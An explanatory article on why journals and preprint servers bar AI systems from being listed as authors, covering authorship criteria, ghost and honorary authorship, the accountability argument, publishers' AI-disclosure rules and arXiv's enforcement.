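# AI systems as credited authors and the authority of the claims they sign

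## What an author's name tells readers

An author line, or byline, is the list of names under the title of a scholarly paper. The names almost always belong to people, but in recent years some researchers have listed an AI system, usually a large language model (LLM). LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that write and reason in language. Nearly all journals now forbid listing an AI system as an author. Understanding why the ban matters, and how an AI name might affect readers who still see one, requires knowing what an author line does when everyone on it is human.

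Most readers see an author line on either a journal article or a preprint. Journals normally publish a paper only after peer review, in which an editor asks other researchers to judge the manuscript and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Preprint servers, such as arXiv and bioRxiv, are public archives that post papers before peer review, so their readers have less to judge a paper by besides the text and the names.

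### Credit, accountability and a source cue

The author line assigns credit, which matters for jobs, grants and reputations, and identifies the people who must answer for errors. It also gives readers a source cue, which is information about who is speaking, separate from the argument, that they use to judge a claim. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules are a reference point well beyond medicine, opens with credit and accountability. It has no comparable rule for the source cue, though the cue can strongly influence readers.

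In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a real submission to a finance journal to measure how an author's name affects peer review. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor invited more than 3,300 potential reviewers. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation gave no name, and the manuscript showed Smith's name alone, Inoua's name alone, or neither. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw Inoua's. Smith's name also raised ratings on matters that reviewers could check for themselves, such as whether the data supported the conclusions.

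A reviewer who knows Smith's record has some reason to expect good work from him, so part of this effect may be sensible. The experiment cannot separate that part from borrowed authority, which is the extra belief people give a claim because of a credited name, beyond what the name justifies. To separate them, we would need to know which group of reviewers judged the paper correctly, and nobody does. The experiment also rests on one paper and one very famous author.

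Weaker cues seem to have much less effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied only the author's country and university. Of 36 comparisons, two were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the less prestigious university. Any average effect on the 16-point rating scale was probably below 0.3 points. The ratings were survey answers with no consequences, and Nielsen and his colleagues acknowledge that real reviewing might show a larger effect. Still, the two studies together suggest that an affiliation influences readers much less than a name they already associate with achievement.

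### Who counts as an author

The ICMJE definition goes back to 1985, according to UKRIO's *Authorship in Research Publication 2-week Challenge*, a course from the UK Research Integrity Office. The current text dates from January 2026, when ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI. An author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
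2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Authors earn credit by contributing to the research and drafting the paper, and they take responsibility for the result by approving it and agreeing to be accountable for it. To protect junior staff, ICMJE says that anyone who meets the first criterion, contribution, should get the chance to take part in drafting, reviewing and approving the manuscript. It leaves the research group, not the journal, to decide who qualifies, so editors take the author list largely on trust. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* warns that the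 criteria are "not always practical", since the work behind a paper varies by discipline.

Suppose that Ana Ruiz and Tom Berg publish a test of a cheap sensor for nitrate in rivers. Ruiz designed the study and Berg analysed the readings. Both wrote and approved the text and take responsibility for it, so both are authors. They acknowledge their head of department, who raised the money, and a colleague who corrected the English, but do not list them as authors, because ICMJE does not count funding or language editing alone as authorship. Ruiz and Berg need written permission from both helpers to thank them, since readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement of the results.

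Ruiz and Berg take a correction formula from an older article by Mei Lin, which they cite so that readers can check the formula there. As a cited source, Lin answers only for her own article and may never have seen the new paper. The statistics program that Berg ran is a tool. He gives its name and version in the methods section so that others can repeat the analysis, and if the program has a bug, he and Ruiz are responsible for correcting the paper.

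If Berg uses an LLM, ICMJE calls for help with writing to be disclosed in the acknowledgments and help with data analysis in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars authors from listing an AI system as an author or citing AI-generated material as a primary source. Putting an LLM in the acknowledgments is a little awkward, because people must consent to being named there, and a program has no endorsement to give or withhold.

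### Ghosts and guests

Long before LLMs, credit, accountability and the source cue did not always attach to the same person. *Authorship*, a set of reflections from a network of journal editors, distinguishes ghost authors, who did enough to be listed as authors but are not, from ghost writers, whose contribution falls short of authorship but should have been disclosed in the acknowledgments. It treats both as deception, chiefly because a writer paid by a company can shape a text that then appears under academic names.

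A guest author is named on a paper without having done the work. Quaia and Crimi’ (2021), in *Honorary Authorship*, describe guests as senior people whom the real authors add for their influence, hoping to improve the paper's chances of publication or its impact. The real authors want the guest's name as a source cue. Colleagues give each other "gift" authorship in the hope of a return favour, and "honorary" authorship often goes to the head of a department simply for holding that position.

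Estimates of honorary authorship depend on how it is measured. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, a meta-analysis, pooled 19 surveys of fairly low quality. When researchers judged their own latest paper, 26 percent thought it had an honorary author if they were given no criteria, and 18 percent did if they were shown the ICMJE criteria. The share rose to 51 percent when survey teams collected each coauthor's contributions and applied the criteria themselves. Some of that gap must come from self-deception or politeness, and some from criteria that many researchers do not accept. In the social sciences, *And the credit goes to …* found at least one honorary author by the ICMJE standard on about 43 percent of some 1,900 papers, and ghost authors on about 3 percent. It also found 134 named authors who had contributed nothing.

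A review article on the weedkiller Roundup had both ghost and guest authorship problems. Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro signed the review in 2000, and it concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit brought out internal emails from Monsanto, the maker of Roundup. In one, an employee proposed that company staff write a new paper while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way. The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after other papers had cited it 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

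The three signatories gave the paper the standing of independent experts, which Monsanto's own staff could not. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who requested the retraction, give an example in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). In a 2011 publication, the Canadian Forest Service relied on the review to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, and told readers that reviews by such highly qualified toxicologists were the most credible sources available. The signatures also failed to provide accountability, because when the journal's editor finally looked into the matter, Kroes and Munro were dead and Williams did not reply.

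Both the finding and the retraction are still disputed. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its policy on ghostwriting. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, points out that the acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists, which implies that they were helpers rather than authors. In a July 2026 editorial, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues demanded that the journal reverse its decision. They argue that the editor showed no scientific flaw, and that later reviewers with access to all the data came to similar conclusions. Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that a publisher is investigating two more glyphosate papers over ghostwriting claims (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*). The editor-in-chief of the journal concerned,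 *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, signed the July editorial.

Even if Borgert and colleagues are right about glyphosate, the author line could still have done harm. A review's writers decide which studies to count and how heavily, and a reader who cannot redo that selection has to trust their judgment. The editor who retracted the glyphosate review complained that it relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed. The writers' identity is therefore part of the evidence in a review, much more than in a calculation that anyone can repeat.

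### Crowds and pseudonyms

Particle physicists have the opposite problem, because they name everyone and the list becomes too long to be informative. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. The names filled most of its 33 pages, and the text took nine. The teams list everyone because they see no fair way to divide the credit, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). Such a list doesn't show who calibrated which detector, so readers probably rely on the names of the two experiments instead. ICMJE lets a group sign under a group name, but says each member who counts as an author should meet all four criteria.

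Some groups publish under the name of an invented person. Since the 1930s, a group of mostly French mathematicians has published as Nicolas Bourbaki and kept its current membership secret. Members forgo individual credit for the books. Readers still came to trust the name, with good reason, because the members argue over every draft and publish only what all of them accept.

French campaigners created the fictitious author Camille Noûs in 2020 to protest against individualism and metrics in research, and invited scientists everywhere to add the name to their papers. The instructions in Laboratoire Cogitamus' *Camille Noûs* supply an affiliation, an email address and, for journals that ask what each author did, the statement that Noûs "contributed to the collegial construction of the standards of science". Within about a year the name was on nearly 200 papers. Science's *Who is Camille Noûs,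 the fictitious French researcher with nearly 200 papers?* (2021) reported that an editor at *Solar Physics* refused to take such papers, on the ground that every author must contribute substantially and take responsibility. Unlike Bourbaki's name, which is backed by people who have read and approved the text, Noûs's can appear on a paper that only its other authors have seen.

### Contributor statements and guarantors

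Journals have tried to make the author line more informative by adding a contributor statement, which lists what each person did. ICMJE strongly encourages editors to adopt a policy on these statements because a name alone does not show what someone contributed, though it concedes that the statements leave open how much contribution is enough for authorship. They usually use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard set of fourteen roles such as data curation and funding acquisition, with an optional grade of lead, equal or supporting. Elsevier, PLOS, Springer Nature and Wiley all collect these roles and print them in articles, according to Dublin Core, a body that works on metadata standards. Until recently, Crossref, a registry of publication records, could store only one role per contributor. Its *Schema 5.5 now available* describes a format that holds several.

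Detailed declarations make padding easier to spot, as the jump from 18 to 51 percent in the health sciences suggests. But they still depend on authors being honest, since the line that Noûs's inventors wrote for her would meet the requirement as well as any other.

Some journals also ask for a guarantor, a named person who takes responsibility for the whole paper. The corresponding author has a narrower role, which under the ICMJE rules is mainly to communicate with the journal and respond to queries after publication. A guarantor is most useful when responsibility is spread across a long list of authors. But naming one does little to change how readers judge a paper by its authors' names, because people who skim the paper or see it only as a citation still see just the names.

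### Byline, label and statement

AI can enter this system in three forms, which rules and experiments treat differently. The examples in the table continue the invented river paper.

| Form | What it is | In the river paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI byline | An author line that names an AI system as author or coauthor | "Ruiz, Berg and ChatGPT" |
| AI label | A notice to readers that AI wrote all or part of a text, without making the AI an author | "Contains AI-written text", above the article |
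| AI statement | A passage in which the human authors say whether and how they used AI | "We used an LLM to write the analysis code and checked its output by hand" |

ICMJE forbids listing AI systems as authors and requires a statement disclosing their use, in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the manuscript. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks users to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and the committee warns that failing to disclose may in some circumstances be misconduct. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) takes the same position in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024). It lets authors declare AI use in the relevant section of the manuscript, in a separate declaration or through a "publication facts label", which is close to an AI label. Readers may react differently to a label and a byline,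 for example by taking the label as a warning and the byline as a credential.

The forms also differ in whether they appear outside the paper. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) published AI-generated papers under the name Rachel So and noted in each one that Rachel So "is an AI scientist". A reference list or Google Scholar profile shows only the name, which looks human. In August 2025 a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited one of the papers, and Monperrus and his coauthors think the student probably did not know that Rachel So was an AI.

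## Why journals do not accept AI systems as authors

Most bodies that set rules for scholarly publishing decided within a few weeks in early 2023 not to allow AI systems as authors. They have since rewritten their rules on using AI several times but have kept this ban. Their main reason is that an author must answer for the work, which an AI system cannot do. The argument is sound on the whole. However, its usual wording would also exclude some people whom journals accept, and it leaves one kind of paper with no eligible author.

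### How the rule spread

The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) published recommendations on 20 January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the first was that only humans can be authors. Springer Nature and the *Science* journals took the same position the following week, as Sankaran (2023) reported in *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and nearly 3,000 journals in all, announced that it would not credit a language model as an author because such a tool cannot take on the responsibility of a human author. It had noticed several forthcoming papers that credited one. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that "an AI programme cannot be an author".

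The two publishers agreed that AI could not be an author, but disagreed about how researchers could use it. Springer Nature let researchers use LLMs if they recorded it in the methods or acknowledgements. Thorp banned AI-generated text, figures and images, and warned that breaking the rule could count as misconduct on a par with plagiarism. Less than a year later, in November 2023, the *Science* journals began to accept AI-written text if authors disclosed the tool, its version and the full prompt. Times Higher Education's headline, *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), is a little misleading, because the journals kept their ban on listing AI as an author.

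According to UKSG (2023), a British association of libraries and publishers, arXiv also ruled out AI authors on 31 January 2023, partly because a program cannot agree to the server's terms. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, did the same on 13 February. COPE (2023) said that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" and also gave two legal reasons, discussed below.

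*Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post published in The Scholarly Kitchen that March, called the bans a "knee jerk reaction" to a handful of attempts to credit AI systems, some of which looked like experiments meant to test the limits of authorship. It argued that publishers had focused on an obscure issue and neglected the many ordinary uses of LLMs in research. This was a fair criticism of the first statements, which offered little to a researcher who wanted to use an LLM to summarise articles, but it is less fair to the later ones, most of which cover ordinary uses at length.

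In May 2023 ICMJE added a passage to its definition of authorship that rules out chatbots, on the ground that they cannot answer for a paper's accuracy, integrity or originality. WAME revised its own text at the end of that month. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), written for WAME's board, cites two ICMJE criteria in particular that a chatbot fails, final approval of the text and accountability for it. It does not argue that a chatbot fails the other two, contribution and drafting. The ban therefore does not depend on denying that an AI system can do a large share of the work.

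When ICMJE gave AI its own section in January 2026, it repeated the reason for the ban almost word for word and extended it from chatbots to "other AI-assisted tools". Most of the new text is about the use of AI. ICMJE now begins by acknowledging that LLM use is "ubiquitous" and that LLMs hold promise for science. It tells every journal to adopt an AI policy and warns editors and reviewers against uploading manuscripts to systems that may not keep them confidential.

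### What the current rules require

Publishers now agree on who can be an author but disagree about what authors should disclose, and some have changed their disclosure rules in opposite directions. In 2025 Springer's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* stated that LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria" and exempted AI copy editing from disclosure. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* has dropped the word "currently", calls human accountability "non-transferable" and asks authors to declare AI copy editing. The August *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) put naming an AI system as an author in a "red" category of forbidden acts, along with fabricating data.

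The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading computing society, at first required authors to disclose any content that generative AI had created, and to disclose when in doubt (ACM, 2023). It has since dropped that requirement for writing but kept it for research, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of ACM's 2027 conference on recommender systems.

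The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, tightened its rules in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) stresses that authors remain responsible for everything they submit. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) gives the details, including a ban on using AI to draft opinion pieces and letters to the editor. A McMaster University library guide reproduces the 2024 journal policy of the American Psychological Association (APA).

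The two mathematical societies in the table below also differ. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts COPE's statement, while the London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names uses that matter to mathematicians, such as finding ideas and constructing proofs. Elsevier sets out its rules in *Generative AI policies for journals*. John Benjamins, a publisher in linguistics and the humanities, revised its *AI Policy* (2026) in late November.

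| Publisher or society | AI author? | What authors must disclose | Where | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | No | Generative AI used in the research or the manuscript, including for copy editing | Methods, and an AI Use Declaration at the end | No exemption for text |
| Elsevier | No | Tool, purpose and extent of human oversight | A separate declaration; methods for research use; captions for images | Basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks; assistive technology for disability |
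| JAMA Network, from RheumNow | No | Tool, version, maker, dates, how and where authors used it, and that they take responsibility | Acknowledgments; methods for research use; legends for charts | Grammar and spelling checks |
| APA, from McMaster University | No | Use of a generative model in drafting | Methods, with a citation | Grammar checkers, citation software, plagiarism detectors |
| ACM, from *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* | No | AI used for methods, data, code, analysis or figures | Methods | AI-assisted writing |
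| London Mathematical Society | No | Any use, including for ideas, calculations, proofs and language | The relevant point in the paper, or acknowledgements | None |
| American Mathematical Society | No | Which tool, and how authors used it in writing, images or data | Methods or a similar section | None |
| John Benjamins | No | Rewriting, code, illustrations, data analysis, translation of sources for use | A statement in the article and in the covering letter | Spelling and grammar; formatting references; translating sources for a first look |

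Publishers' rules on AI differ, so an author who moves between publishers could easily break one by accident. For example, John Benjamins lets authors format a reference list with AI without disclosing it, though it advises them to use a reference manager instead. Elsevier asks authors to declare if an AI tool has selected, collated or edited the references. The JAMA Network forbids formatting references with AI, because its editors keep receiving citations to papers that do not exist.

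The rules on citing an AI system also seem to conflict. The APA asks authors to cite the model they used, while the ICMJE tells them not to cite AI as an author. An author can probably satisfy both by citing the model as software, as they would a statistics package.

Some publishers may ask for evidence to support the statement. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* reserves the right to ask authors for their prompts and outputs, and Elsevier expects authors to be able to produce similar records if an editor asks.

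### The accountability argument

The reasoning behind the whole "AI author?" column fits in a few lines:

1. Every author of a paper must be able to answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a paper.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author of a paper.

The Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives an even shorter version of the argument. It says that authors must be able to take responsibility for their work and concludes, "as a corollary", that they must all be real people. This follows only with a second premise, which the journal leaves unstated, that only real people can take such responsibility. The argument is valid with both premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

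The first premise is a rule that journals made for themselves. A novelist can be an author without promising to investigate anything, but journals ask for more because other people build on papers, use them to treat patients, and need someone to turn to when a result looks wrong. Journals define authorship partly by accountability and then find that only accountable beings qualify, which a critic could call circular. But because the definition has a purpose, the critic would have to show that some other definition serves readers better.

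Answering for a paper involves at least explaining it and bearing the consequences if something is wrong. Explaining it includes replying to queries, finding the data, and looking into suspected errors and correcting them. Mandryk (2023), in *ACM Publications Policy*, describes the possible consequences for ACM authors who submit references that a chatbot made up. An editor could treat the references as falsification. If a reasonable person would have recognised the violation as wrong, the penalty is a one-year publication ban and a letter to each author's dean, chair or supervisor.

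The second premise is doubtful if answering for a paper only means explaining it, but much stronger if it also means facing consequences. An LLM can explain why a paper uses one statistical test and not another, rerun the analysis and draft a correction, and it may well do so faster than a busy professor. It can also produce the sentence "I agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work", but doing so doesn't commit it to anything. A journal can't report it to a dean, and it loses nothing if it is banned from publishing. Developers also replace their models, so an editor who asked "ChatGPT" about a paper it was credited with five years earlier would probably be asking a different system from the one that worked on the paper.

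Listing a chatbot as an author would give editors no additional person to hold to account, even if its developer agreed to answer for the paper. The developer might seem a natural stand-in because, as Zielinski and colleagues note, a chatbot has no other affiliation. But the company's staff would have to do the answering, and the journal would have to ask whether they qualified as authors.

### Conflicts of interest, copyright and licences

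COPE also says that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", cannot manage copyright and licence agreements or declare whether they have conflicts of interest. Both points are true, but they support the ban less well than the accountability argument does.

A conflict-of-interest declaration is useful because the person who signs it knows their own interests and risks something by lying. Zielinski and colleagues object that a chatbot has no legal standing to sign one. Still, an interest may exist even if the chatbot cannot declare it. If researchers use a company's LLM to write a review of that company's products, readers have good reason to want to know. The human authors can and should tell them, whether the LLM is named in the byline or only in the methods section. An AI system therefore cannot complete a form that authors complete, but the conflicts of interest it covers can arise with any use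 of AI tools.

Copyright and licensing are even weaker grounds for excluding AI systems. A publisher needs permission to print a paper, and an LLM cannot give it. But journals already credit authors who have no copyright to transfer. US government scientists have no US copyright in papers they write as part of their official duties, and journals still list them as authors. The harder copyright problem concerns the humans. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) reports that the US Copyright Office has argued that prompts alone may not be enough to make a person the legal author of what an AI system produces. People who sign a publisher's licence for AI-generated text may therefore be granting rights they do not hold, and leaving the AI out of the byline does not fix this.

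Zielinski and colleagues add that most jurisdictions require an author to be a legal person. Legal personality would not settle who can sign a research paper either. A company is a legal person that can hold copyright and sign contracts, yet ACM accepts only "an identifiable human being" as an author and does not allow collective authorship. If a parliament gave AI systems legal personality, COPE's two legal grounds would be much weaker, but editors would still have to ask whether the system could take meaningful responsibility for a paper.

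### Testing the argument on hard cases

Read literally, the first premise excludes authors who have died, since they can neither explain the work nor be penalized. ACM still lets authors list a colleague who met its criteria but died or became incapacitated before publication, if the estate or next of kin agrees. ICMJE's definition makes no exception for death, so a strict editor could read it as excluding anyone who died before approving the final version.

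A defender of the argument can revise the premise to say that an author must have been able to take responsibility for the work, and that if that person no longer can, another author must be there to do so. This admits a dead colleague but not an LLM. It also fits ACM's wording, since listing the dead as "co-authors" implies that somebody else remains to answer for the work. But listing a dead author gives an editor nobody new to question. ACM makes the exception to give dead researchers the credit they earned, so it is evidently willing to put credit ahead of accountability in at least one case. Mandryk notes that the same policy excludes animals, communities and a "sentient landscape" from authorship. ACM has combined the accountability rule with a simpler one that authors must be human.

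None of the 5,154 physicists who signed the Higgs boson paper could have checked all of it. If answering for a paper required being able to verify every part, papers from large collaborations would have no authors.

ICMJE asks only that an author be able to say which coauthors are responsible for which parts, and have confidence in the integrity of their work. ACM is less consistent, because it requires each author to take "full responsibility for all content" but concedes that authors may not all be equally accountable. Under either rule, an author must make sure that somebody looks into a problem. A specialist in one detector can do that for a calibration she doesn't understand by passing the question to a colleague who does.

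A person does have to answer the question in the end. Suppose a reader of the invented river paper finds an error in the analysis of the nitrate readings. Ruiz refers the reader to Berg, who is responsible for the analysis and has to sort out the error, even if an LLM wrote his code. If "ChatGPT" were the responsible author, Ruiz could refer the reader only to a program. Somebody would have to run the program, judge whether its reply was right and decide whether to correct the paper, and that person would be doing an author's job.

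Journals face a harder case when an AI did most of the work. Suppose Ruiz types a short request and an LLM chooses the question, analyses public data on rivers and writes the paper. The LLM arguably meets ICMJE's first two criteria and fails the last two. Ruiz can approve the paper and agree to be accountable for it, but she can hardly claim a substantial contribution. Neither meets all four criteria, so the paper has no eligible author.

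Most of the policies would keep such a paper out. Elsevier considers it inappropriate to generate parts of a manuscript without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author, and John Benjamins forbids anyone to create a work with AI and present it as original human research. But the accountability argument shows only that the LLM cannot sign, which doesn't justify excluding the paper. A journal that wanted to publish the result, perhaps because it was correct and useful, would have to let Ruiz sign for work she did not do. She could not do so honestly under ICMJE's definition, and would be tempted to exaggerate her part, as guest authors always have.

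It is also unclear how much Ruiz could answer for. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* expects that researchers who run a fully automatic system will know its input, settings, output and logs, but not every decision it made. The post compares this with trusting Excel, whose internal workings few researchers know, but concedes that AI research agents have not yet earned the same trust. Ruiz can still promise to investigate complaints and withdraw the paper if necessary, though she may be less able to promise that she would find the error.

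### Why a more capable AI would not qualify

The accountability argument does not depend on how good the AI is at research. If an LLM wrote papers that never contained a mistake, editors would have less need to hold anyone accountable and might reasonably spend less time checking. But if a complaint did arrive, they would be no more able to hold this LLM accountable than a bad one. Careless people qualify as authors because editors can ask them to explain themselves, and they can lose something if the explanation is poor.

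The policies sometimes blur this by adding claims about what LLMs can do. ICMJE warns that AI output may be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased", but properly treats this as a reason for authors to check the output. Zielinski and colleagues go further when they write that no AI tool can "understand" a conflict-of-interest statement. That claim about machine minds is disputed, and they don't need it, since they also say that a chatbot has no legal standing to sign.

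Claims about ability also go out of date. In 2023 Mandryk warned authors that ChatGPT was well known for inventing plausible references. Xexéo writes that in 2026 the references from ChatGPT 5.4 are almost all correct. If journals had banned AI bylines because of invented references, their case would have weakened with each new model. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing*, a preprint, similarly criticises SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science and the APA. It approves of their aims, including human accountability, but objects that their policies rest on strong claims about LLMs that are often oversimplified and true only of particular products.

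The second premise, that an AI system cannot answer for a paper, would be harder to defend if a system had a lasting identity and a track record across papers, and could lose something it valued when its work proved wrong. Springer's old phrase "do not currently satisfy" left room for such a change. But these conditions concern the system's standing among the people it deals with, and a system could become far better at science without meeting any of them.

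### Credit without responsibility

One objection is that the author line also gives credit, so an AI system's inability to be responsible does not settle whether it should be listed. If an LLM found the key idea, leaving it out gives the humans credit for something they did not do. Xexéo points out that a rule against AI authors leaves open how to represent a contribution that is neither authorship nor the work of an irrelevant tool. ACM's treatment of dead authors strengthens the objection because it shows that a publisher can credit someone it cannot hold to account.

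The usual reply is that the AI can be credited elsewhere. Mandryk confirms that AI tools may appear in the acknowledgments of ACM papers, and an AI statement can record that an LLM proposed the central idea. The LLM loses nothing, because it has no career to advance. Accurate credit matters instead to readers and to hiring and promotion committees, who learn more from a sentence describing what the LLM did than from its name in a list.

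If a journal instead printed the AI's name in the byline with a note that it is there for credit only, the note would stay in the paper, like the notes about Rachel So, and would not appear with the name in an index. According to ICMJE, MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, lists every name on the byline as an author.

This reply works only if the humans disclose what the AI did. Otherwise, the ban on AI bylines gives them credit for the AI's work as well as their own. ACM's new rule is therefore riskier on this point than the London Mathematical Society's. Much of the contribution of a theoretical or critical paper is in the writing, so if researchers need not disclose AI-assisted writing, readers may be unable to tell whose argument they are reading.

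### Whether the rules encourage concealment

Another objection, which has some support, is that restrictions encourage authors to hide their use of AI. RheumNow reports that very few authors disclose AI use, and that some keep quiet because they fear a biased review or are unfamiliar with the procedure. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* argues that banning or stigmatising AI writing will "reward concealment".

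Most of this, however, concerns rules on using AI and has little to do with the byline. Researchers who may not list ChatGPT as an author can still describe in full what it did, and at most journals the paper remains eligible for publication. The ban on AI authors therefore doesn't by itself give them a reason to hide AI use. They do have a reason if disclosing it would prevent publication. This was true under the first *Science* policy, which treated AI-written text as a breach. It is also true for anyone who drafts a letter to a JAMA Network journal with an LLM, since the journal can't publish the letter if the author discloses this but may well publish it otherwise.

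Publishers have tried two remedies. ICMJE's warning about misconduct will deter authors only if they think they might be caught. ACM no longer requires authors to disclose AI-assisted writing, so those who stay silent about it are not breaking a rule. The blog post's author welcomes this change, arguing that readers learn almost nothing from a line such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing", and would like ACM to end special disclosure for research uses as well. The author would rely instead on logs, code and version histories that let others inspect how a result was produced. These records would be more useful than a one-line statement to the few readers who open them. Most readers will not open them, and under ACM's rule they will learn nothing about how AI shaped the text.

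## How preprint servers enforce human authorship

Preprint servers forbid AI authors, as journals do, but without peer review they have fewer ways to find out who or what wrote a paper. On arXiv, the largest server, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in its subject category. They do not referee submissions or give feedback on those they reject.

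Preprint servers depend heavily on the people named on a paper. arXiv considers their standing when it decides who may post, and can later suspend them for a careless paper. SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, does not peer-review research, but its *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires that "authors are correctly identified". This requirement should keep out papers with invented authors, though papers with weak arguments can still pass.

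Readers may also give a paper some credit just for being on the server. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says that in computer science and AI a complete paper on arXiv can confer status by itself. Moderation doesn't justify that status, because nobody at arXiv checks whether the results are right.

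### arXiv's authorship rule

The policy that arXiv adopted in January 2023, which UKSG reproduced in full, requires authors to report any significant use of sophisticated tools, including AI that generates text. Under the policy, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they were produced, and authors should not list AI tools as authors. The wording has barely changed since, though arXiv has added "biased content" to the faults that authors must answer for.

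The ban on AI authors rests on the accountability argument. For human authors, arXiv's wording is stricter than ICMJE's. ICMJE makes every author accountable for ensuring that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, while arXiv holds each author fully responsible for all the contents. If Berg's LLM puts a made-up reference into the invented river paper, arXiv holds Ruiz responsible too, even if she never read that section, so coauthors have a good reason to read each other's text.

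arXiv's rule on reporting AI use is looser than its ban on AI authors. Significant use should be reported "consistent with subject standards for methodology", but arXiv does not define "significant". A mathematician who got a key step of a proof from an LLM and a physicist who used one to polish a few paragraphs must each guess what their field expects. The ban does not block every AI byline either, since one paper appeared on arXiv with Claude listed as an author before the name was removed.

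### From endorsement to appeal

Someone who wants to post on arXiv for the first time needs an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address at a university or other research institution was enough. Since then, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to vouch for the newcomer, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, presented the change as a response to a rise in fraudulent submissions. According to *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians with an institutional address may still receive automatic endorsement if they have claimed a paper that a coauthor submitted.

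arXiv tells endorsers that they should know the person or see the paper, but need not read it in detail or check that it is correct. People who have already posted in a section do not need a new endorsement there. The system can therefore keep out some fake researchers, but it reveals little about how a real researcher wrote any particular paper.

arXiv moderates papers after submission. If a quality-assurance tool or a moderator flags a paper, arXiv holds it for closer review. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the number of held papers has grown even faster than the rejection rate.

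In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit LLM output without checking it. He wrote on X that if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of this, "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to the technology news site 404 Media. His examples included hallucinated references, which cite works the AI invented, and leftover remarks from the LLM to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. The rule allows authors to use AI and to write prose that sounds like AI, so 404 Media's headline about arXiv banning researchers who "submit AI slop" makes it sound broader than it is.

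According to a news report carried by techyes, a moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, and authors can appeal. Readers can also complain about a paper that is already online. arXiv treats posted papers as part of the permanent record, but it can withdraw a paper or post a note of concern beside it.

The penalty is a one-year ban. Dietterich said that after the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue would have to accept each paper before its authors could post it. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer review first in "a number of cases", usually for three papers. Both versions rely on journals and conferences for checks that arXiv cannot do itself.

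Coauthors who agreed to be on a paper share responsibility for it. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish that member, though arXiv might also suspend them. Sigurðsson has also seen people with no connection to a collaboration add its name to their papers without telling it. arXiv treats adding authors without their knowledge as major misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned. These submitters were trying to borrow a collaboration's authority, which they could do without listing an AI as an author.

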